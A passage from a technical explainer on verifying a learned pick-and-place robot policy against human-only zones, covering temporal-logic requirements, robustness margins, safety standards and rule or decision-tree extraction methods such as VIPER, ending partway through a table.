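# Checking a learned pick-and-place robot against human-only zones by means of its explanations

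## The work cell, the learned policy and what a check must establish

A pick-and-place robot is an arm that picks up a part in one place and sets it down in another. For a long time, engineers programmed these arms point by point and kept people away from them with a fence. In some workplaces, people and arms now share the floor, with some areas reserved for people. These human-only zones, or forbidden zones, are regions of the workspace that no part of the robot or its load may enter.

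An engineer can check a programmed arm against the zone by laying its path over the floor plan. A robot that has learned its task has no such path, because its behaviour comes from a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read as instructions. One alternative is to derive a readable explanation from the robot's behaviour, such as a short list of if-then rules or a graph of its usual moves, then test it against the safety requirement and compare it with rules an expert wrote. The explanation does not control the arm, which limits how far this check can protect people.

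### States, actions and policies

A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance where the gripper is and whether it holds a part. An action is something the robot can do next. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard frame, the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy π picks an action based on the state, written π(s) = a. Some policies return probabilities over actions instead of a single action. A learned policy is one obtained by training.

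In reinforcement learning the robot tries actions, often in simulation, and receives a reward after each. Training adjusts the policy so that the expected sum of rewards rises. Q-learning, one of the basic methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. Each correction applies to the state the robot has just left. When there are too many states for a table, a network supplies the estimates, and its output for a rarely visited state depends largely on its training on other states.

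The reward also limits what training can achieve. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) rewarded a small wheeled robot for moving closer to its target, subtracted a small fixed amount per step, and gave +1 for arriving or −1 for hitting an obstacle. A designer who also wants the robot to avoid a zone has to add a penalty for entering it, but a large enough gain in reward elsewhere can outweigh that penalty.

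The policy does not control the transition function, which describes how the world responds to an action. The policy can pick "east" and the gripper can still end up elsewhere because something slipped. This is partly why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain than a single one. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues point out that showing which inputs drove one action does not explain how that action serves the longer goal or how the robot would handle its possible consequences. Those consequences are what matter for a forbidden zone, because an action that is harmless where the robot takes it can lead to a state in which the next action is harmful.

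### Which cell next, and how the joints move

Robotics usually separates task planning from motion control. Task planning selects the next action, such as which cell of the workspace the gripper should move to, and motion control computes how the joints must turn to get it there. The two constrain each other, since a sensible plan may have no feasible motion. In task and motion planning, a check between the symbolic plan and the motions sends the plan back when no motion can carry it out, according to *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour.

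Rules of the form "if the gripper is here, go north" belong to task planning. They describe which cells the gripper passes through, but not where the elbow swings. A check on such rules therefore depends on a motion controller that keeps the whole arm where the plan assumes it is. Many recent systems do not separate task planning from motion control. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs low-level arm actions directly, so an engineer who wants cell-level rules for it must first translate its behaviour into cells.

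### The example cell

This work cell is invented, and its figures are illustrative. Its floor is a grid of 200 mm wide cells in 5 columns and 4 rows. Cell (x,y) is in column x, counted from the west, and row y, counted from the south. The robot picks up a part at (1,1) and places it at (5,1). The human-only zone, cells (3,1) and (3,2), lies between them. We consider only the carrying leg, so the gripper always holds a part and the state is just the cell the gripper occupies. There are 18 states, one for each permitted cell.

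An engineer who knows the task has written four expert rules:

- if x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2, go north;
- if x ≤ 4 and y ≥ 3, go east;
- if x = 5 and y ≥ 2, go south;
- at (5,1), place the part.

Under these rules, the gripper moves from (1,1) up to row 3, along it to column 5 and down to the target. The run has 9 decisions (8 moves and one place action), each made in a different cell. The direct route along row 1 needs only 4 moves but goes through the zone. No expert rule covers (4,1) or (4,2), because the engineer did not expect a loaded gripper there.

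The learned policy behaves as follows. The table puts north at the top.

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 4 | east | east | east | east | south |
| y = 3 | east | east | east | east | south |
| y = 2 | north | **east** (expert rule: north) | zone | east (no expert rule) | south |
| y = 1 | north | north | zone | east (no expert rule) | place |

The learned policy and the expert rules agree in all 9 decisions of the normal run. They differ at (2,2), a cell the normal run never visits. Once in 2,000 cycles, however, a slip at (2,3) leaves the gripper at (2,2), and the policy then moves it east into the human-only zone at (3,2), where a person may have a hand.

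The example does not depend on how the fault arose. The network may have had little experience of (2,2) and generalised from the neighbouring cell (2,3), which the robot crosses in every cycle and where east is the right action. The route from (2,2) through the zone is also shorter, at 4 moves compared with 6 for the permitted route around it.

### Why a high task score is weak evidence

The usual measure of a learned policy is its success rate, the share of runs that complete the task. In simulation, the test for success is often a goal predicate, a yes-or-no question about the final state. Wan and colleagues note that such a test ignores everything that happened earlier in the run. Suppose that after the slip the gripper crosses (3,2), which is in the human-only zone, and comes out at (4,2). The policy then moves it east to (5,2) and south to (5,1), where it places the part four moves after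 the slip. The run counts as a success, so a policy that enters the zone this way once in every 2,000 cycles can have a success rate of 100 per cent.

Recording zone entries separately helps, but rare entries are still easy to miss. If entries occur independently at a rate of 1 in 2,000 cycles, the probability that a 1,000-cycle trial contains none is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 0.61. An engineer would need roughly 6,000 cycles for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

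Measurements on real learned policies support this. Amir and colleagues trained 780 navigation policies for the wheeled robot with three algorithms, keeping only policies that reached at least 96 per cent success in training. They then used a verifier, a program that searches all inputs within given bounds for one that breaks a stated property. It found that 752 of the 780 policies had at least one sensor reading that led to a single-step collision, in which the robot drives forward into an obstacle although it could have turned away. Only 2 policies satisfied both the collision properties and three further properties about endless turning on the spot.

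That result shows that bad inputs exist but does not estimate how often a robot would meet them. A policy that fails on one odd sensor reading counts the same as one that fails every day. The researchers also reproduced flawed behaviour on a physical robot, so the violations were not merely artefacts of the mathematics. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, found a similar pattern for rules about wasteful turning. All 60 conventionally trained policies that had passed an 85 per cent success cutoff broke two of the three rules for some input.

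Both studies concern small networks that steer a wheeled base. More recent evidence on robot arms comes from *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which monitored seven large robot policies in two simulated suites of household and tabletop tasks, with 50 runs per task. It divided the number of violations by the number of times a safety rule was triggered, for example by the start of a grasp, so that a policy would not look safe merely because it attempted little.

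In LIBERO, the simpler suite, the more successful policies were also safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations. In RoboCasa365, the more complex suite, the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that the more successful policies were less safe, but it was based on five policies and was not statistically significant. The data do support the weaker conclusion that success is not a reliable measure of safety across tasks. Failed runs carried 1.7 to 7 times the risk per event, but successful runs also contained violations. In plating and serving tasks, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per event, compared with 0.06 for the average run. None of the safety rules in *SafeManip* describes a human-only zone, and all the runs took place in simulation.

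The evaluation should therefore score task success and safety separately. The benchmark *MANIGUARD* (2026) monitors each run without intervening, so the run continues after a violation and receives one verdict on the task and another on safety. The example cell needs the same separation, with one score for whether the part arrived and another for whether the gripper stayed out of (3,1) and (3,2).

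### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A check that works through explanations can support any of three claims:

- **The explanation satisfies the requirement.** A robot that followed the recovered rules would stay out of the zone.
- **The explanation matches the policy.** The recovered rules and the learned policy pick the same action, over some stated set of states.
- **The policy satisfies the requirement.** The robot, driven by the learned policy in the actual cell, stays out of the zone.

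Only the last of these protects a person, because the policy is what drives the arm.

In the example cell, an explanation can satisfy the requirement while the policy violates it. Suppose the engineer logs a few hundred normal cycles and recovers rules from them that are identical to the four expert rules. These rules never lead into the zone from any cell they cover, so the explanation satisfies the requirement, and they match the policy in every logged decision. The policy still enters the zone after a slip, which the rules miss because no logged cycle included (2,2). An explanation can also violate the requirement where the policy does not. An oversimplified rule such as "below row 3, go east" would lead into the zone from (1,1), where the real policy goes north. When an explanation fails, the engineer therefore still has to check whether the policy does the same thing.

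The claims about the explanation together establish the claim about the policy if the rules and the policy agree in every state the robot can reach, including those it reaches through slips. Starting from the same state, both then take the same action and face the same possible next states at each step, so every run of one is a possible run of the other. If no run under the rules enters the zone, no run under the policy does either. Near-agreement does not guarantee this. Rules that matched the policy in 17 of the 18 permitted cells (94 per cent) could still differ from it in cell (2,2).

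Saulières's survey separates policies that are understandable by their form, such as a policy that consists of rules from the outset, from surrogates, which are readable models that imitate an opaque policy. It lists 54 works of the first kind and 34 of the second. A proof about the rules of a rule-based policy is a proof about the policy itself, so the question of matching does not arise. For a surrogate, somebody has to measure how well it matches the policy it imitates.

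The claim about the policy must also specify the initial states and the model of the environment, both of which the engineer chooses. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe verification as proving that every run of the policy in its environment, from any initial state in some set, satisfies the specification. The learned policy in the example passes, with a correct proof, if (1,1) is the only initial state and the model contains no slips. The same policy fails if the model includes the slip or the initial states include (2,2). Wan and colleagues note more generally that a formal guarantee holds only as far as its criteria, state estimates and assumptions about the dynamics fit the actual task.

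Falsification and run-time monitoring are weaker methods but still useful. Manganaris and colleagues describe falsification as a search for a run that breaks the specification. Finding such a run, called a counterexample, proves that the policy can violate the specification, but a search that finds none does not prove that the policy satisfies it. Run-time monitoring tracks the robot as it works and can halt it when something goes wrong, which is useful in a cell with people in it but provides no evidence about the policy beforehand.

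These distinctions determine the order of work. The engineer first turns the zone into a requirement that any given run either meets or violates, which includes deciding how much space the gripper's load takes up. The engineer then extracts rules or a behaviour graph from the learned policy and tests both the extracted model and the policy itself against the requirement. A comparison with the expert rules shows where the policy departs from what the engineer intended, and people who read the explanations may judge the policy differently from a program that checks them. Even if the policy passes, the engineer still needs to search for ways it could enter the zone, repair it, and add a safeguard that blocks unsafe actions during operation before stating what the check supports.

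## Writing the forbidden zone as a testable requirement

The requirement "Keep out of the human area" does not specify whether it applies to the robot's elbow, whether the robot may cross the area when nobody is there, or how close is too close. A program can test only a requirement that is either true or false for a given run, so the engineer has to decide these points first, and these decisions can change whether the same robot passes.

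### Never enter, and never enter while a person is present

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a run unfolds. It combines yes-or-no predicates about a state with operators such as G (always), F (eventually), X (in the next state) and U (until). In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) applied such a logic to a model of a welding cell at a UK company, where a worker and a robot arm share a workbench.

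Let z stand for "the gripper is in the zone" and p for "a person is in the zone". The strict requirement is

G ¬z

or "always not z". The normal run in the example cell satisfies it. The run with the slip violates it on reaching (3,2), and nothing the robot does later can undo that. A more lenient requirement is

G ¬(z ∧ p)

which forbids only shared occupation. It lets the robot take the direct route along row 1 whenever the zone is empty. In return, the cell needs a sensor for p, and the check is only as good as that sensor. This requirement can also become false through no action of the robot, because a person may reach in while the gripper is already crossing. An engineer who wants to judge only the robot's own decisions could write

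G ((¬z ∧ p) → X ¬z)

meaning that a gripper outside an occupied zone is still outside one step later. This version, however, lets a gripper that was already inside carry on moving next to the person's hand. Some rule about reacting is therefore necessary. In Gleirscher and Calinescu's hazard table, simultaneous use of the workbench requires a safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stays powered but does not move, and normal operation resumes after the worker has left. With s for "the robot has stopped", the first half of that rule becomes

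G ((z ∧ p) → F≤k s)

where k is the largest number of steps the robot may take to stop. Without k, a robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy the formula.

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these. To require progress as well, the engineer can add F g, where g means "the part is in place", and give it a separate verdict from G ¬z. This works better than the single formula ¬z U g, which requires the gripper to deliver the part and to stay out of the zone until then. That formula permits entry after delivery, and a robot that halts for good because somebody has walked up to it violates the formula, even though halting is often the right response.

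The logic that Gleirscher and Calinescu use can also express a limit on probability, for instance that the gripper enters the zone in at most 0.1 per cent of cycles. The learned policy in the example would pass, because the slip that sends it into the zone happens in 0.05 per cent of cycles. It fails G ¬z if that formula has to hold for every possible run. A limit on probability is reasonable where no design can rule out an entry, but this one would allow 200 entries over 200,000 cycles. The formulas are short, but only experiments can show whether people read them correctly.

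### A margin in millimetres

A yes-or-no verdict treats a gripper that passes 1 mm from the zone like one that passes at half a metre. Signal temporal logic replaces the predicates with inequalities about measured quantities, and it can return a number as well as a verdict. Let d(t) be the distance from the gripper to the edge of the zone at time t, counted as negative inside the zone. The strict requirement becomes G (d > 0), and its margin, which the literature calls robustness, is the smallest value d takes during the run:

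ρ = min d(t)

A run satisfies the requirement if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. For compound formulas, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, "not" reverses the sign, and "eventually" takes the largest margin over time.

In the example cell, the normal run comes closest to the zone at the centre of (3,3), 100 mm away, so its margin is +100 mm. The run with the slip passes through the centre of (3,2), 100 mm inside the zone's nearest edge, so its margin is −100 mm. The normal run would still pass if the recorded positions were off by less than 100 mm. The margin also helps a program search for violations, because it can look for runs with smaller and smaller margins instead of trying runs at random until one fails.

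The lenient requirement needs a second distance, q(t), from the person to the zone. Its margin is the smallest value over time of max(d(t), q(t)), because the requirement is met as long as either the gripper or the person is outside the zone. If the gripper is 100 mm inside while the nearest person is 600 mm away, the margin at that moment is +600 mm. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s would cover that distance in less than 0.4 seconds, but the margin does not account for speed unless the engineer writes speed into the requirement.

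Sampling can also miss an entry into the zone. If a gripper travels at 1 m/s and its position is sampled ten times a second, it moves 100 mm between samples, far enough to cut across a corner of the zone without any sample falling inside it.

### What counts as being in the zone

So far we have treated the gripper as a point. Suppose it now holds a 300 mm part by the middle, so the part extends 150 mm from the gripper. At (3,3), which the robot crosses in every cycle, the gripper is 100 mm from the zone. If the part points at the zone, its end is 50 mm inside, yet "gripper in zone" is false throughout the run.

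ISO 10218-2 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025), which covers industrial robot applications and robot cells, defines a "robot application" to include the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot and its gripper, so the load the robot carries is part of the application. The preface lists the emphasis on the application, rather than the robot system alone, among the main changes from the 2011 edition.

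A common remedy is to keep treating the robot as a point and enlarge the zone by the distance the robot and its load stick out. Here that distance is 150 mm, which means adding one 200 mm grid cell all round. The enlarged zone covers columns 2 to 4 in rows 1 to 3, leaving 11 permitted cells instead of 18. The only way from (1,1) to (5,1) is then up column 1, along row 4 and down column 5, a route of 10 moves. The extra 50 mm rules out no usable cell with this part. Since the part can point in any direction, it can reach the zone from the centre of every added cell, including (2,3) and (4,3), which are 141 mm from the zone's corners.

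The margins of three runs, with the gripper passing through the centres of the cells, show how much depends on the predicate:

| What must stay out | Normal run through row 3 | Run with the slip, through (3,2) | 10-move route through row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper alone, original zone | +100 mm | −100 mm | +300 mm |
| Gripper and part, part pointing any way | −50 mm | −250 mm | +150 mm |
| Gripper alone, zone one cell larger | −100 mm | −300 mm | +100 mm |

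The learned policy fails the first predicate once in 2,000 cycles. It fails the other two in every cycle, as do the expert rules, because both the policy and the rules take the robot through row 3. More training on the same task would not fix this. The engineer who wrote the rules considered the gripper but forgot the part it carries.

The robot could keep the shorter route if the part always lay east–west along row 3, because the gap between the part and the zone would then be 100 mm minus half the part's width. The state would have to include the part's direction, which would double the 18 states even with only two directions, and some component would have to guarantee that the part lies east–west. The later sections return to the point-sized gripper and the original zone, where a run violates the requirement only when the gripper itself enters (3,1) or (3,2).

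### Elbows, links and the motion between cells

A robot's elbow can hit a person as easily as its gripper can. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* describes the general practice of computing the required distance separately for every pair of moving parts, counting each link, the tool and the load as parts of the robot. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, used a method that needs less computation. They calculated the position of each link from the joint angles, drew one box around the whole arm and measured the distance from the person to the box. This is safe because the box is never farther from the person than the arm is, but an arm stretched diagonally fills little of its box, so a zone test based on boxes would raise many false alarms.

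The arm also needs room to stop. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* uses the volume that the robot, its tool and any attached part would sweep if the robot had to brake at a given moment. Requiring that volume to stay outside the zone is stricter than G ¬z, because a robot fails if it is still outside the zone but moving too fast to stop before entering.

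Rules about cells do not constrain the elbow's path, because a seven-joint arm can hold its gripper in one spot with its elbow in many places. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Discrete Planning and Continuous Execution for Redundant Robot Manipulators*, measured how far the gripper's path and the motion of the joints can diverge. They trained a Q-learning planner on a three-dimensional grid, drew a smooth curve through the planned points, sampled it about every 5 mm and had a simulated seven-joint arm follow it in 150 tasks. A standard solver computed the joint angles for each sampled point.

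The gripper stayed within 1 mm of the reference points in every task, but the joints moved much less smoothly. In about one step in twenty, the combined change in the joint angles exceeded 0.64 to 0.94 radians (37 to 54 degrees), depending on how crowded the scene was. In those steps the gripper moved about 5 mm, while the links behind it may have swung through a large part of the workspace. A second solver, which limits each joint's step and pulls the joints towards the middle of their range, reduced that figure to about 0.01 radians but took roughly 50 times as long to compute. Peak joint accelerations fell by a factor of three to four in the published results, less than the tenfold reduction claimed in the abstract.

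Yan and colleagues tested for collisions only at the gripper end, so their planner's 100 per cent success rate does not show whether the robot's elbow touched anything, even with the smoother solver.

Motion between cells can break the requirement too. The robot in the example moves only north, south, east and west. If it could also move diagonally, as in Yan and colleagues' planner, a move from (2,2) to (3,3) would start and end in permitted cells but touch the zone's corner halfway. Smoothing a path can also break the requirement, because the curve leaves the straight lines the engineer checked.

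An engineer can write readable rules that cover the whole arm by stating them in joint angles. Jafarian, Zare and colleagues (2026) did this for the UR5, a six-joint industrial arm, in *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators*. They sampled 300,000 random arm positions in a simulator, which labelled each as colliding or collision-free, and trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on half of them. They then extracted 23 rules from the trees. One predicts a collision if the second joint is below −90 degrees and the third is above 45 degrees, which an engineer can compare with the layout of the cell. Evaluating the rules takes about 4 microseconds per position, about 23,000 times faster than their unoptimised physics simulation.

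The rules have modest accuracy. When they were set to catch most collisions, precision was around 0.67, so about one warning in three concerned a position that was free. A false warning only makes the robot take a detour, but a missed collision is dangerous. Jafarian and colleagues found that missed collisions clustered where clearance is small, as it is when a robot passes close to a forbidden zone. They recommend using the rules as a fast first filter, then running a physics simulation of the planned motion before the robot carries it out. The rules hold for one fixed layout and were tested only in simulation. The same method could label positions by whether any link of the robot is in a human-only zone, but it would have the same weakness near the zone's edge.

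### What the standards ask for, whatever the policy does

Safety standards do not rely on the robot choosing good actions. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the technical manual of the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, distinguishes several spaces around a robot. The maximum space is everything the arm, tool and workpiece can reach. The restricted space is the part of the maximum space that limiting devices allow them to reach, and the operating space is the part the task uses. A learned policy can affect only the operating space. A human-only zone within reach of the arm must therefore lie outside the restricted space, so that a limiting device stops the arm there even when the policy picks "east" at (2,2). OSHA also warns that some movements in a complex program happen so rarely that workers may not expect them, and the slip in the example leads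 to such a movement.

Axelent, a manufacturer of machine fencing, explains that a fence does not count as such a device because it is meant to keep people out, not to keep the robot in. Hard stops and position switches do count, and so does safety-rated software that meets at least performance level d. These levels run from a to e and grade safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Even if the example robot ran only one cycle an hour, it would enter the zone about 500 times as often as level d allows a dangerous failure. The levels were designed for failures of control equipment, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

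ISO 10218-2:2025 sets a performance level for each safety function according to its risk, whereas the earlier edition often required level d for all of them, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer SICK. The companion standard for the robot itself, ISO 10218-1:2025, introduces two classes of robot. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, very weak robots usually need only level b, but the large majority of robots belong to the other class, which has higher requirements.

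The new edition also absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. One of its methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. The required distance is

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

and Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, worked it out for a robot moving at 2.5 m/s and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. Their total was 2.922 m. A reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a stopping time of 0.5 seconds reproduce it:

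| Term | What it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | the person's approach until the robot stands still | 1.6 m/s × 1.0 s = 1.600 m |
| Sr | the robot's travel before it begins to brake | 2.5 m/s × 0.5 s = 1.250 m |
| Ss | the robot's travel while braking | 0.072 m |
| C | how far a body part can intrude before the sensor notices | left out |
| Zd, Zr | errors in the measured positions of person and robot | left out |

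The real distance would probably be longer. Himmelsbach and colleagues took the braking distance from a data sheet, but an arm that slows evenly from 2.5 m/s to a stop in half a second travels 0.625 m, which would bring the total to about 3.5 m. Using the more accurate of their methods, Bricher and Müller found measurement errors of up to 0.15 m in the position of a person within 4 m of their camera. For the robot's position, they found an error of about 0.01 m.

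The example grid measures 1.0 m by 0.8 m. With the robot at full speed, this method would stop it long before a person could put a hand in the zone. Slowing the robot has a limited effect on the required separation, because 1.6 m of it allows for the person's own approach, and that part shrinks only if the robot reacts or stops sooner. For closer work, the standard offers power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it below the thresholds for pain or injury. The formula does not depend on how well the policy behaves, so a proof that the policy avoids the zone would not reduce the required separation.

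### Whether a learned component may carry a safety function

The EU Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, allows learned safety functions, but it requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The same requirement applies to such systems when they are built into a machine. The regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and, according to the text adopted in 2023 and since corrected, applies from 20 January 2027. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stopped learning before delivery.

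The component's purpose matters more than how it was developed. On a plain reading, a learned policy that only decides where to carry parts does not ensure a safety function, as long as another device keeps the arm out of the zone. If the manufacturer removed that device and relied on the policy's training instead, the policy would become the safety function.

In presenting Halos, its safety platform for robots, the chip maker NVIDIA argues that conventional safety engineering assumes orderly surroundings and fails once robots leave their cages. It calls AI-driven safety "the key". NVIDIA sells the platform, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Halos also includes a separate safety processor that has its own power supply and clock and is physically isolated from the main computing hardware.

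Bricher and Müller give some evidence that learned perception can save time. Their networks located a person in camera images, and the robot slowed only when some part of the body came too close. In a screwing task, this shortened the cycle by more than 15 per cent compared with a laser scanner, which cannot distinguish a person from other objects. The experiment involved one person and one task, and they state that the system is not certified or ready for use. In certain poses, the networks did not detect the person. This is worse than a position error, which the engineer can add to the required distance as Zd, because a system that does not detect a person has no distance to compare with the requirement.

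In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient but rejects giving it responsibility for safety. The strongest technical reason for that position is that it is hard to show that a learned component fails rarely enough. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a conventional safety circuit from data on its parts and from its built-in fault detection. A network can miss a person even when all its hardware works perfectly, and often only testing can show how frequently this happens. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours, a test would have to run for about 3 million hours without a failure, in conditions that match the workplace. NVIDIA refers to an emerging standard for AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, so the rules for such evidence are still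 being developed.

The harm a mistake can do also depends on whether the component can relax a limit or can only make the robot slower or more distant than a conventional system would. Unneeded caution wastes time, but wrongly relaxing a limit can lead to someone losing a hand. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed relaxing a limit, although with a simple temperature threshold and no learning. When a thermal camera detects nothing warm, their formula treats an approaching object as a machine and drops the term Sh. Their wide-angle camera could not distinguish a person from an empty room beyond about 2 m, so at those distances the formula would have removed the 1.6 m that protects the person.

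## Recovering rules and behaviour graphs from a learned policy

The engineer needs a readable model of the policy to test against the written requirement. The model may be a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, a temporal-logic formula or a graph. In each case, the engineer chooses predicates that describe a state, records the policy's action in many states and fits the model to those records. Finally, the engineer tests the model on states not used in the fitting and measures its fidelity, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the policy.

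### Predicates, records and fidelity

The choice of predicates limits what any model can express. Suppose the engineer describes each cell of the example by four facts: whether it lies below row 3, whether the zone is directly to the east, whether it is in column 5 and whether it is the target. Cells (2,1) and (2,2) then have the same description, although the learned policy goes north from (2,1) and east, into the zone, from (2,2). No rule written in these predicates can match the policy in both cells, but a rule that uses the coordinates x and y can distinguish them.

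The records should contain the action the policy picked, not just the movement that followed. If the policy picks east but the gripper slips from (2,3) to (2,2), someone who reconstructs actions from positions would record south. An engineer who can run the network separately from the robot can also feed it any state and read off the action. In the example, 18 queries would reveal the whole policy. A real arm has too many states for that, since ten values for each of seven joint angles already make ten million combinations.

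Suppose the engineer has only a log of normal runs and fits a decision tree to it, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. CART, a standard algorithm for this, tries every possible question, keeps the one that best separates the actions, and then does the same within each group. From the 9 decisions of the normal run it produces a tree with three questions and four answers, 7 nodes in all, which is equivalent to these rules:

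- if x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 2, go north;
- if x ≤ 4 and y ≥ 3, go east;
- if x = 5 and y ≥ 2, go south;
- at (5,1), place the part.

Only the first rule differs from the expert's, which stops at x = 2. The log contains no decisions in columns 2 to 4 below row 3, so the tree can extend "north" across those cells without contradicting any record. A tree returns an action for every cell, but its output doesn't show how many records, if any, support that action.

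The fidelity of this tree depends on which decisions the engineer counts:

| Decisions compared | Agreement with the learned policy |
|---|---|
| The 9 cells of the normal run | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| All decisions in 2,000 cycles, one of them with a slip | 17,997 of 18,000 (99.98%) |
| The 18 permitted cells, each counted once | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| The 9 permitted cells outside the normal run | 6 of 9 (67%) |

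After the slip, the tree and the policy differ in three decisions, one of them inside the zone. Testing the tree on a random held-out tenth of the log would show close to 100 per cent agreement, because the test decisions would come from the same cells as the rest. Runs that start in other cells, or slips the engineer introduces in a simulator, are a harder test.

A fidelity figure also needs a baseline, because a model that always predicted "east" would match the policy in 11 of the 18 permitted cells (61 per cent) without describing anything useful.

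### Decision trees by imitation

If a tree fitted to logged runs has to drive the robot itself, its errors can build up. One wrong answer takes the robot to a state that the learned policy never visited, and there the tree has no data to go on. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this by collecting records in the states that the tree reaches. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

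1. Run the learned policy and record each state with the action the policy picked.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree choose the actions, and in every state it reaches, record the action the learned policy would have picked.
4. Add these records to the earlier ones, fit a new tree and go back to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

If an early tree in the example is limited to one split, CART returns "if x ≤ 4, go east, otherwise go south", which matches 6 of the 9 logged decisions. From (1,1), this tree goes east to (2,1), a cell that no normal run contains, so even a longer log of normal runs would not cover it. VIPER records the learned policy's action there, which is north, and adds it to the training data for the next tree. Collecting such records requires an unfinished tree to control the robot, so the robot must be simulated if people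 would be nearby.

VIPER does not look for states in which the learned policy is wrong. Once the tree reproduces the normal run, its runs pass through the same cells and reach (2,2) only through the slip. Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 runs each for the video game Pong. In the example cell, the probability of at least one slip in 800 runs would be about 0.33 (1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^800). The engineer can improve the chance of reaching (2,2) by starting some runs in other cells.

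VIPER also gives some records more influence than others. It resamples them with the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward to expect from state s if the learned policy carries on as usual, and the minimum is over the available actions. The weight is therefore what the worst possible action would cost. It is close to zero where all actions lead to much the same result, and the tree can afford to be wrong there.

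Bastani and colleagues justify the weighting with an artificial corridor problem, which shows that a policy can agree with the best policy at almost every step and still fail completely. The agent starts in the middle. The best policy goes left and turns off just before the end to reach the largest reward, while a slightly smaller reward lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left differs from the best policy only at the turn, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns almost as much as the best policy, although the two disagree at every step except the last.

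The weights measure lost reward, as estimated by the learned policy's Q-values. If the reward barely penalises entering the zone, or if the network underestimates the consequences at (2,2), VIPER will give that cell little weight, however much it matters to the engineer.

In Pong, the network and a tree with 769 nodes both scored the maximum of 21. DAGGER, the earlier algorithm on which VIPER builds, treats all mistakes alike and needed a tree with 7,967 nodes for the same score. In half-cheetah, a simulated running task with continuous movements, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4 per cent less than the network's 4,189. The Pong network worked from images, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, so somebody had already chosen its predicates.

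These figures are task scores and are only weak evidence of fidelity. Bastani and colleagues wanted a tree that could replace the network, and they did not report how often the two picked the same action. In a simplified version of Pong, a verifier found a starting position from which their 31-node tree could miss the ball. The original network did not have that fault, although it may have had others.

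Trees of this size are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace which conditions led a deep tree to an action, but a person cannot do the computation unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, so they may be larger than necessary.

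Even in the example, a tree that matches the learned policy in all 18 permitted cells needs at least 13 nodes if each question compares x or y with a number, while the tree from the log has 7. The extra questions separate cells below row 3 that the robot rarely visits. An engineer who prunes the tree to make it easier to read and judges the result by the log would cut these questions first, including the one that reveals the fault at (2,2).

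### Boolean rules for one action at a time

A decision tree tests the same condition first for every state, whereas Boolean rules list the conditions under which the policy takes one particular action, in the form "if A, or if B and C, then turn". *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) recovers such rules from an agent that crosses a 5-by-5 grid to a goal while avoiding squares of lava. The lava resembles a forbidden zone because stepping into it ends the run.

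The agent's network received an image of the whole grid. For the rules, McCarthy and colleagues described only a 3-by-2 patch of squares in front of the agent and noted whether each held lava, a wall, the goal or nothing. They trained the agent three times and ran each version in 500 grids it had not seen before. It reached the goal in 97.0 per cent of runs. An algorithm that trades accuracy against simplicity then looked for rules that predict whether the agent turns or goes forward, and after that for rules that predict the direction of the turn:

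| Condition | Predicted action | Share of cases in which the agent did this |
|---|---|---|
| Lava ahead | turn | 0.99 |
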